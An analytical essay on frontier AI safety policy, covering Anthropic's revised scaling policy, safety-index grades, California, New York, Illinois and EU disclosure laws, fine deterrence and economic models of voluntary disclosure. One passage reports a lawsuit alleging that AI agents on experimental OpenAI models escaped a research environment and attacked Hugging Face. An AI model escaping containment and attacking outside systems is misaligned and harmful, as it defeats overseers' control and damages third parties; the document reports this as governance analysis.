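Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything, and they ask why other companies should make such a promise if Anthropic can't.

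Anthropic can fairly reply that it had always said it would update the policy, and that it announced the change instead of quietly ignoring the old text. It may also be right that a lone pause would achieve little. But a promise to pause would only matter when pausing would hurt the company, most likely because competitors would keep going. Anyone who trusted Anthropic more because of the pledge had reason to think the company had already taken this into account.

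The company's reasoning also weakens the case for relying on voluntary commitments. If competition makes it unreasonable for one firm to stop, the same is true for every firm, including those that care most about safety. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement. A national law would solve only part of this problem, since it wouldn't bind foreign competitors.

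SB 53 was in force by February 2026 and required Anthropic to follow its published framework. The law didn't prevent the change, because it lets developers amend their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons.

### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger points. Reviewers called this "moving goalposts". Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify.

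The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes the index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June.

| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- |
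| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

The institute gave the experts grading scales based on absolute standards of performance, not on companies' own promises, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still fail. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator. One of the ten indicators behind the information-sharing grades is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, calling for a ban on superintelligence. A reader who disagrees with that statement has reason to discount those grades a little.

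According to the index, more than a year after the Seoul deadline for publishing safety frameworks, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had not published one, and the reviewers were still urging Mistral to publish a full one.

The institute acknowledges that it, like Wang and colleagues, has difficulty telling poor safety from poor disclosure. It didn't try to grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely publish enough to judge. It sent them a questionnaire to fill some of the gaps, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer. It also had to assume that official reports were truthful. The three companies with the best grades all answered the questionnaire. They may well be the safest, but an equally careful company that disclosed less would have got a lower grade.

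### What the pledges created

Defenders of voluntary commitments think compliance scores miss the commitments' main benefit. No AI company had a frontier safety framework before September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to a proposal METR made that year and counts twelve companies with a framework at the time of writing. Several people interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called the 2023 commitments a good first step, because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, credits company frameworks with providing a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

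It's difficult to know how much of this behavior the pledges caused. The first companies to sign the White House commitments averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the second group, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to what the commitments asked for. Anthropic wrote its safety framework months before the Seoul summit, and OpenAI had one by the end of 2023.

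The Seoul deadline is better evidence that voluntary commitments can change what companies do. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first safety frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the deadline passed. They might have done so eventually without a summit, but the timing suggests that promising to publish by a specific date prompted them. By the time California's legislators voted on SB 53 later that year, most large developers had already written a safety framework, so developers could hardly argue that writing one was impractical.

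## What the disclosure laws require and how they are enforced

California's legislators were not content with voluntary safety frameworks because not all developers reported enough to protect the public, according to SB 53's opening findings (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York and Illinois have since copied most of California's wording. The EU's AI Act goes further by making testing itself compulsory.

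### The four laws compared

The table draws mainly on the legal texts. The state texts are SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The EU texts are *Article 55* of the EU's act, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, and *Article 101*, as published by the European Commission.

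| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who is covered? | Models trained with over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500m yearly revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
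| Must the firm test? | Only as its own framework provides | Only as its own framework provides | Only as its own framework provides | Yes |
| What must it publish? | Framework; a report with each new model | Same as California | Same, plus a redacted audit report | No safety report under Article 55 |
| What goes only to the authority? | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Incident reports; documents on request |
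| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model |
| False statements | Banned, with a good-faith exception | Same as California | Same as California | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes | Through a general EU directive |
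| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They also let companies redact what they publish, for reasons such as trade secrets and security.

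The state laws cover any developer whose models are available to users in those states, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Only a handful of models exceeded the computing threshold when the law firm wrote, but it cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

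A developer that trains such a model but earns less than $500 million a year has lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about the model (such as its intended uses), report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states, the civil penalties for violating these duties apply only to large developers, so a start-up that hid an incident would break the law without owing a penalty under it. California's attorney general might still be able to sue under the state's unfair-competition law, which covers unlawful business practices in general.

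### Which laws require a test

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". They must also carry out and document red-teaming. These duties apply even if a company's own policy requires less.

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois have no equivalent. Each requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so skipping a test is a violation if the framework promises that test, and probably isn't otherwise.

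California and New York require nearly identical frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical, but New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires them only to describe how they approach it. A regulator who thought a framework too vague would therefore have a slightly easier case in New York.

From 2028, Illinois will require a large developer to hire a third party each year to audit whether it has complied with the act's framework and transparency rules. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls, but doesn't have to run any model evaluations. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. This will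 at least give outsiders an independent assessment of whether a company followed its own policy, which the researchers who scored the White House commitments couldn't get.

### How the EU's voluntary code works

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives more detail on how to meet the act's duties. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard, while others must show the European Commission "alternative adequate means" of complying. Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025, but the act's duties still apply to it.

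Most of the relevant companies signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Signatories don't have to devise and defend their own method of complying, and the Commission must take their commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The White House Accord is also voluntary, but a company that doesn't join has no federal duty to meet in another way.

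### Who receives the reports

In California, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. Large developers also send it their summaries of internal-use risks, normally every three months. Employees can report wrongdoing to the attorney general. From January 2027, both offices must produce yearly reports containing only anonymised and combined information, so readers may learn how many incidents occurred but not which companies were responsible.

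New York's RAISE Act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and large developers pay the office's costs. These developers must file a disclosure statement naming their main owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

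The office can also write rules, which may matter more in the long run. It may consider requiring further reports or publications, including more information after an incident, without an amendment to the act. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act closer to California's law, but they gave New York a regulator with more room to add requirements.

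That regulator can fine a company only $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. The attorney general has to sue for larger penalties. Illinois similarly divides the work between its attorney general and its emergency management agency, both of which receive incident reports.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives incident reports and supervises the developers. It can ask for documents and demand access to a model to evaluate it. The Commission can fine a company for refusing that access or giving an incomplete answer. None of the three state laws gives an agency a comparable power to demand access to a model and test it.

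### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) described the case as a possible first test of the law. OpenAI disputed the allegation and said it was "confident" in its compliance. No penalty appears to have followed.

The case shows that the law turns a disagreement about what a company's framework means into a legal question, which is awkward because the company chose the wording. The watchdog couldn't sue for a penalty itself, since only the attorney general can. New York and Illinois go further and expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. California does let employees sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

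The state took much stronger action after an incident in July 2026. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days.

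Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta also said his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). On 16 November the state sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

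The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs in the preceding weeks that they had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that such tests took place under strict control and constant oversight. If the state can prove that, those assurances will become part of the case against OpenAI. A court has yet to decide whether the allegations are true.

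The first big case over a frontier developer's conduct in California doesn't depend on SB 53, the law written specifically for frontier developers. The complaint's caption instead cites the state's unfair-competition law and its public-nuisance statute, probably in part because these older laws offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, while the complaint also asks for an injunction and for abatement, meaning an order to remove the danger. SB 53 could still be relevant, since an unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute.

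The EU deliberately started more slowly. Its duties for the most advanced models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine companies until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In the meantime, the AI Office received information from developers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission still says it prefers to try these talks first and use its formal powers if they fail. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have fined any developer under these rules.

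That isn't much evidence that the EU's rules are weak. The Commission's powers were only four months old, and before imposing a fine it must share its preliminary findings with the company and hear the company's reply. The company can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Whether the fines are large enough to deter

Suppose that breaking a rule would gain a company an amount *g*, and that the authorities would detect and punish the violation with probability *p*. If the company cares only about money, a fine *F* deters it only if

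*p* × *F* > *g*.

For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about 53 minutes of revenue. Even if the company were certain to be caught, the fine would deter only violations worth less than $1 million to it. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, that limit falls to $250,000.

The comparison with a day's revenue exaggerates the problem a little, because revenue isn't the same as the gain from breaking a rule. Suppose a company skips a test promised in its framework and releases a model a week early. If the new model raises revenue by only 2%, the extra week is worth about $3.8 million before costs. Even if the state were certain to catch the violation, a single $1 million fine wouldn't outweigh that gain, and neither would a $3 million fine for a repeat offence in New York or Illinois. The state might count several violations, but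 at California's maximum fine it would need at least four, even with certain detection.

An EU fine of 3% would be $300 million for the same company, or about 11 days' revenue. To deter the same early release, the Commission would need only about a 1.3% chance of catching it. If the violation gained the company a full day's revenue, the Commission would need about a 9% chance. Because the fine is a share of turnover, it grows with the company, while a fixed maximum matters less as the company grows.

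These figures assume that the Commission would impose the maximum fine, which it may well not do, because the act requires fines to be proportionate. In California, a $1 million fine may still be enough to make a large developer post a framework online or send the state a quarterly summary, since doing so costs very little. The fine is a much weaker deterrent when following the framework would delay a valuable launch, which is when the framework matters most.

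The probability of detection deserves as much attention as the size of the fine. California can learn of a violation from its own investigations, from outsiders who compare a company's documents with its conduct, or from the company's employees. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and report to directors every quarter.

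California's SB 53 requires almost the same anonymous reporting channel as the Illinois law, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the channel as an Illinois improvement. New York's act differs more because it has no whistleblower provisions. A New York official would have to rely more on general employment law to protect the people best placed to notice a skipped test.

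The EU's power to demand documents and models should make violations easier to find, provided it has enough staff to use that power. Even a large fine can be a weak deterrent if violations are very unlikely to be detected. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

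A company may also not know that an incident has occurred. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident doesn't help before that discovery. New York's deadline can start before the developer reaches a firm conclusion, once it has learned enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder to delay reporting through a slow internal inquiry, but it doesn't help if nobody at the company has noticed anything.

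### What else deters a company

Losing the European market could be far worse than the fine for a company that sells widely there. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If Europe provided a fifth of the $10 billion company's revenue, and one model accounted for half of that, withdrawing the model for four months would cost about $333 million, slightly more than the maximum fine. The Commission would presumably be reluctant to do this to a product that many European businesses use, which makes the threat less certain.

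Lawsuits under older laws also carry more risk for companies than SB 53's penalties alone. A court could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, and a subpoena can expose internal documents that the company would never have published. A company facing such a suit has to worry about what its staff wrote as well as what it told the public. Florida has taken the same route as California. In June 2026 it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT, as Fortune (2026) reported. Florida's attorney general said the company had suppressed internal safety warnings.

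A violation may also frighten customers and investors, especially at a company that markets itself as careful. That risk probably deters Anthropic or OpenAI more than a $1 million fine does. But the risk to reputation works best as a deterrent when outsiders can see the violation, so it doesn't solve the problem of detection. It also does little to deter a developer whose customers care mainly about price and performance.

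### The federal government's reversal

The US government briefly had a reporting requirement of its own. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. They had to tell the government their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their red-team tests. The public had no right to see the reports, and a bad test result didn't bar a company from releasing the model.

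President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. The three states later adopted the same computing threshold, but their laws don't replace the reporting of test results to the federal government that the order had called for. Under SB 53, California receives only summaries of a company's risk assessments.

A federal statute would be harder to reverse than an executive order, but Congress hasn't passed one. On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House Accord, opponents in Congress blocked a bill that would have made government review of frontier models mandatory.

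California and New York may let developers meet their incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that is substantially equivalent or stricter. Illinois would also require the federal standard to include independent audits. However, California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could also remove the state's requirements without replacing them with anything as strict.

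## When firms reveal test results without being required to

If Congress removed the state rules without replacing them, developers would still have a commercial reason to publish many of their test results. Customers and investors may assume that a company that says nothing about its model's safety has something to hide. Economists have worked out when this suspicion is strong enough to make a disclosure law unnecessary, and the conditions are hard to meet.

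### Why silence can look like bad news

The argument, known as unravelling, goes back to papers that Grossman and Milgrom published separately in 1981. Suppose every developer runs the same safety test, gets a score from 1 to 5, and can prove its score to buyers. All five scores are equally common, and buyers pay more for a model they think is safer.

If nobody published their scores, buyers would assume that each model had the average score, 3. Developers with a 4 or 5 would then gain by publishing. Once they did, buyers would know that the silent developers had scored 1, 2 or 3, and would assume an average of 2. Developers with a 3 would then gain by publishing too. That would leave only the 1s and 2s unpublished, with an average of 1.5, so developers with a 2 would also publish. Only developers with a 1 would stay silent, and buyers could infer their score.

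The result depends on several assumptions, the main ones of which Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) set out in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*:

- Buyers know that the developer has a result.
- The developer can prove its result and can't fake one.
- Publishing costs little or nothing.
- Buyers notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it.
- Buyers agree on which results are better.
- The developer always gains when buyers think more highly of its model.

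A law against false statements makes the second assumption more likely to hold, so California's ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk could encourage voluntary disclosure as well as regulate it.

The last two are shakier for AI than for most products. A high score on a hacking test may attract a security company and alarm a hospital. Hotz and Xiao show that even when everyone agrees on quality and publishing costs nothing, a firm with a good product may keep quiet, because better-informed buyers can compare products more easily and push prices down. In work that Jin and colleagues summarise, Grubb found that a firm may also withhold good news because disclosing it would make silence harder to explain later. A developer that publishes a biological-risk score for one model will face questions if the next model's system card has none.

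### When outsiders don't know who has tested

The first assumption causes the most trouble. Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) showed that unravelling stops partway if a silent firm might have no results to disclose.

Suppose a model's safety is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A developer has tested its model with probability *p*. If it has tested, it can publish the result or keep quiet. If it hasn't, it can only keep quiet. Buyers who see no result can't tell whether the developer withheld one or never tested. Let *t* be the safety level they assume in that case. A developer that has tested will publish any result above *t* and withhold any result below it.

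The silent developers are therefore a mixture. A share 1 − *p* of all developers haven't tested, and their models have an average safety of one half. A further share *p* × *t* are hiding a result, and their average is *t*/2. If buyers judge silence correctly, *t* must equal the average for the whole mixture:

*t* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *p* × *t*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *t*].

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*.

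If three-quarters of developers have tested, *t* is one third. A third of those that tested withhold their results, which is a quarter of all developers. Another quarter have not tested, so half of the developers that report nothing are withholding results.

| Developers that have tested | Results withheld below | Developers hiding a result | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
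| 50% | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

As the share of developers that have tested rises from half to three-quarters, the share hiding a result also rises, and only then starts to fall. Buyers in this example value models correctly on average, but they can't identify the dangerous ones, because they treat a developer whose model scored 0.05 the same as one that never tested. Developers that really haven't tested also lose out. Buyers value their models at 0.33, although such models average 0.5, because these developers can't prove that they aren't hiding a result.

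The probability *p* applies to each test separately, so it can be well below 1 even though everyone knows that the leading AI companies test their models. Outsiders may be sure that a company ran some biological evaluations without knowing whether it ran one on a version of the model without safeguards. A safety framework that promises a specific test before every release reduces this uncertainty, because a missing result then suggests either a bad score or a broken promise. *Is there more voluntary disclosure if investors are better informed?* (Ebert and Schneider, 2017) supports this with a model of company managers and investors. When investors can learn whether a manager has information but nothing about its content, managers disclose more if investors are more likely to learn that they have it.

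Paid evaluators alone may not get every developer to reveal its test results. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) models a certifier that maximises its profit by designing a service that only some sellers use, which lets the others hide their quality. In the same model, a regulator that cared about transparency would choose a less precise test that more sellers would take. For AI, this suggests that the public could learn more from a fairly crude evaluation of every frontier model than from an excellent one that only some developers buy.

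### What publishing costs

Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure can also prevent unravelling, even when everyone knows that every firm has results. Suppose publishing costs *c*, measured on the same scale as safety. If developers with results below *t* stay silent, buyers assume their results average *t*/2. A developer at the threshold gets *t* − *c* from publishing and *t*/2 from silence. These are equal when *t* = 2*c*, so a cost of 0.1 keeps the worst fifth of developers silent.

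The two problems make each other worse. When only three-quarters of developers have tested, a publishing cost of 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.33 to about 0.44, and the share of all developers who hide a result rises from a quarter to a third.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) gives examples of the work a safety warning might require from an AI company, including independent validation and removing details that attackers could use. A reassuring result needs much less of this work than an alarming one, so the results that outsiders most need to see probably take the most work to disclose.

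### How people interpret silence

Jin and colleagues used a laboratory game to test whether people draw the right conclusion from silence. They recruited 324 people, mostly undergraduates, to play 45 rounds in changing pairs. In each round, a computer showed one player, the sender, a whole number from 1 to 5. The sender could reveal the number or stay silent, but could not lie. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed higher. Everyone knew that the sender had a number, so the problem that Dye identified could not arise.

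Senders revealed a 4 or 5 about 95% of the time and a 3 more than 80% of the time. They revealed a 2 only 44.5% of the time, although unravelling implies that they always should. Hiding a 2 usually benefited the sender, because receivers who saw no number and got no feedback guessed about 2.25 on average. Receivers treated silence as bad news but underestimated how bad it was. In one group, they estimated that senders revealed 28% of 2s, when the true figure was 43%.

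The mistake persisted in a version with ten numbers and 84 new players. When the sender stayed silent, receivers guessed 3.42 on average, though the hidden numbers averaged 2.62. Raising the stakes tenfold hardly changed receivers' losses in percentage terms.

Telling players the true number after every round helped much more. In one group of 90 players who got this feedback, receivers had almost stopped guessing too high in the last 15 rounds. Some players instead saw how often, overall, senders had revealed each number, and their guesses didn't improve significantly.

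Customers of an AI company are more like the players without feedback. They may never learn what a developer withheld, or may learn it years later from a lawsuit. The combined, anonymised reports that California will publish resemble the overall figures more than the round-by-round answers, so they may do little to make people more suspicious of a particular silent company. Large customers and professional investors should do better than students playing for about $27 each. But even a few trusting buyers may weaken disclosure. In the model in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, a small fraction of consumers who always assume a product is safe is enough to reduce firms' incentive to disclose.

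Unravelling is also only partial in real markets. Jin and colleagues note that most restaurants don't display their hygiene grades unless they have to, even when the city sends them a card to put on the door.

American salad dressing manufacturers could choose whether to print nutrition labels until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made them compulsory. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, combined label information with supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the higher-fat dressings did not. The unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content, so even shoppers who understood what a missing label meant couldn't tell a fairly fatty dressing from a very fatty one. When labels became compulsory, sales of the fattest dressings fell significantly.

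Sales could have fallen even if shoppers had been perfectly sceptical, because they could only have assumed that an unlabelled dressing had the average fat content of unlabelled dressings, which made the fattest ones seem less fatty than they were. Either way, the law gave shoppers information that the market had not, even though dressings were cheap to label and the labels were credible. Testing a frontier model is expensive and outsiders can't easily check the results, so a voluntary system would probably leave more undisclosed.

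### Whether disclosure duties discourage testing

Labelling laws work well for salad dressing partly because a manufacturer can easily measure its fat content. Testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon is much harder, and a company that doesn't test has nothing to disclose. Matthews and Postlewaite pointed out in 1985 that sellers may avoid learning about their products for this reason. Shavell argued in 1994 that firms have more incentive to gather information when they don't have to reveal it.

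Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, developed this into the main economic objection to disclosure laws. In their model, each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product will cause. A firm publishes good news and hides bad news when disclosure is voluntary. A mandatory rule makes it publish both, so the information is worth less to it and fewer firms pay for it.

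The earlier example suggests how large the effect could be. Suppose again that three-quarters of developers have tested, and that a developer's payoff is how safe buyers think its model is. Under voluntary disclosure, an untested developer gets 0.33. If it tests, it will publish a result above 0.33 and hide a lower one, so its average payoff is 0.56. It would therefore pay up to 0.22 for the test.

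If the law requires developers to publish every result and they all obey, buyers know that a silent developer hasn't tested, so they assume 0.5. Testing also gives an average of 0.5, because good and bad results cancel out, so the developer has no reason to pay for a test.

Only a quarter of firms' original incentive to test comes from being able to hide bad results. The other three-quarters comes from avoiding the suspicion that falls on firms that disclose nothing. A well-enforced disclosure law removes that suspicion, so firms no longer look bad for not having tested.

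Real developers have other reasons to test, such as finding faults they can fix. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, tests also keep some value under mandatory disclosure, because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either system can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure is better if the extra testing produces enough good news to outweigh the bad news that firms hide, and if the tests aren't too expensive.

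This balance looks less favourable to voluntary disclosure in frontier AI. In the economic model, the people at risk are the product's buyers, who benefit from good test results because they can confidently buy more of a safe product. But the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the AI system involved. They gain little from learning that some other system is safe, and could lose a great deal if a developer hides evidence that its system is dangerous.

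If the law makes firms compensate buyers for all harm, however careful the firms were, buyers no longer need to know the risk, and voluntary and mandatory disclosure become equivalent. This holds only if firms can pay, and no AI company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

If disclosure duties substantially discourage testing, a legislature could reasonably either leave disclosure voluntary and accept that firms will hide some results, or require testing as well as disclosure, so that firms can't avoid bad results by not testing. Polinsky and Shavell themselves say that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information.

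California's law is somewhere in between. Developers must publish summaries but largely choose their own tests, so a developer worried about bad results has a reason to write a narrower framework. Article 55 of the EU's act requires developers to test their models but not to publish the results. Because everyone knows these developers must have results, silence should look more suspicious, and unravelling is more likely to work. It would work better still if the law named the tests, because outsiders can't tell from "state of the art" which results a company has.

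Regulators have difficulty specifying which tests to require because they usually know less than firms about what could go wrong. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples from American product rules. Bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic. A compulsory list of AI evaluations would have similar gaps, and it would go out of date sooner because AI models change faster than these products.

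Some later work limits the objection. *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure* (Schweizer, 2015) found that when two parties bargain over a deal, voluntary disclosure can give a weaker incentive to gather information than mandatory disclosure. In a 2026 paper on product risks, Friehe and Schulte examined how observability, liability and correlation between the risks influence the effect of disclosure rules on testing.

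The answer may also depend on what a company already knows. *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains* (Wong, Yang and Zhukov, 2024) models a firm that can investigate its supplier's social and environmental effects. The market learns most when the firm can investigate privately and choose whether to disclose, unless the firm already knows those effects, in which case the market learns more if investigations are visible and disclosure is compulsory. An AI company whose staff have used a model for months often has a fair idea of what a formal test would find, so its situation is closer to the second case.

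### When a warning speeds up a rival

Safety disclosures also inform competitors. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, it also told competitors that such a model was possible. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". In November 2026, Ding built a mathematical model of the problem of informing competitors, using invented numbers rather than data about how AI companies behave.

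In the model, a laboratory may find verifiable evidence that its AI has a dangerous ability. If it warns the public, defenders can take precautions, such as patching software, but a rival also sees the warning. The rival has a reason to be cautious, because the danger is confirmed. But dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so the rival also has reason to think the laboratory is ahead. That makes catching up more valuable, and the rival may speed up its own research. An advanced laboratory has more to lose if this happens, so it stays silent more often than a less advanced one with the same evidence.

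In Ding's main example, 70% of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the laboratory is advanced. Of the advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding, 18% publish a warning, compared with 28% of the others. The rival therefore treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress, but it still speeds up after 61% of warnings.

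A larger subsidy for warnings persuades more laboratories to issue them, but the rival then speeds up its research more often, which makes an accident more likely. The table shows the results using Ding's numbers, starting from an accident risk of 3.6% without warnings. The last two rows apply Ding's formula to legal duties, assuming that laboratories comply and keep testing as much as before.

| Arrangement | Advanced laboratories reporting a dangerous finding | Chance that a public warning speeds up the rival | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
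|---|---|---|---|
| Public warnings, no subsidy | 3% | 11% | −0.02 |
| Best subsidy (1.725) | 11% | 38% | −0.04 |
| Larger subsidy (3.25) | 18% | 61% | −0.02 |
| Very large subsidy (6.25) | 33% | 100% | +0.08 |
| Larger subsidy (3.25) plus a confidential channel | 31% | 8% | −0.16 |
| Duty to publish every dangerous finding | 100% | 100% | +0.20 |
| Duty to report every finding confidentially | 100% | No public warnings | −0.40 |

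Without a subsidy, warnings always make an accident less likely in this model. The laboratory's only reward for issuing a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, so it does so only when the resulting precautions reduce that risk more than the faster race increases it. A subsidy or any other outside reward removes this guarantee. For example, if frightening announcements bring in customers, a company may publish a warning that makes everyone less safe.

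Adding a confidential channel to public warnings makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large, even though Ding assumes that the channel reaches fewer defenders and reduces risk by a third less than a public warning. Advanced laboratories can use it without alerting the rival. This supports supervisory reporting of dangerous findings, as long as the recipient keeps the secret and passes the warning to people who can act on it. A state emergency office that only filed the report would keep it secret but would not reduce the risk.

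The case against compulsory publication depends heavily on Ding's choice of numbers. In the example, a faster rival adds 4 percentage points to the risk of an accident, while the precautions taken after a public warning remove only 3. If precautions removed 5, publishing every dangerous finding would reduce the risk. Nobody has measured either effect for a real AI warning, and Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

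Ding also recommends requiring confidential logs of evaluations, held by an oversight body or an outside evaluator. Someone could then compare what laboratories found with what they announced. This would reveal the selective disclosure that Dye's argument predicts, without giving competitors the results.

The medical device industry offers some evidence of how competitors respond to bad news. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended a reporting exemption for some devices and released 6 million previously withheld reports of adverse events. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that the rate of innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%, mainly because firms reacted to information about competitors' products. This is the opposite of the race in Ding's model, probably because the reports revealed failures. An AI company that disclosed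 a failure of its safeguards might likewise make its rivals more cautious. But if it published proof that its model could break into a bank, rivals would also learn of a capability they had yet to achieve.

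## What can be verified about a voluntary test

Proving a good test result is often the hardest part of voluntary disclosure in frontier AI, though economists' models of disclosure assume that companies can do it. A developer that says "we tested this model and it was safe" is making four claims: that it tested the model it went on to release, ran the test properly, and reported every relevant result, and that the finding still holds. If any one of these is false, a reader who has confirmed the other three could still be badly misled.

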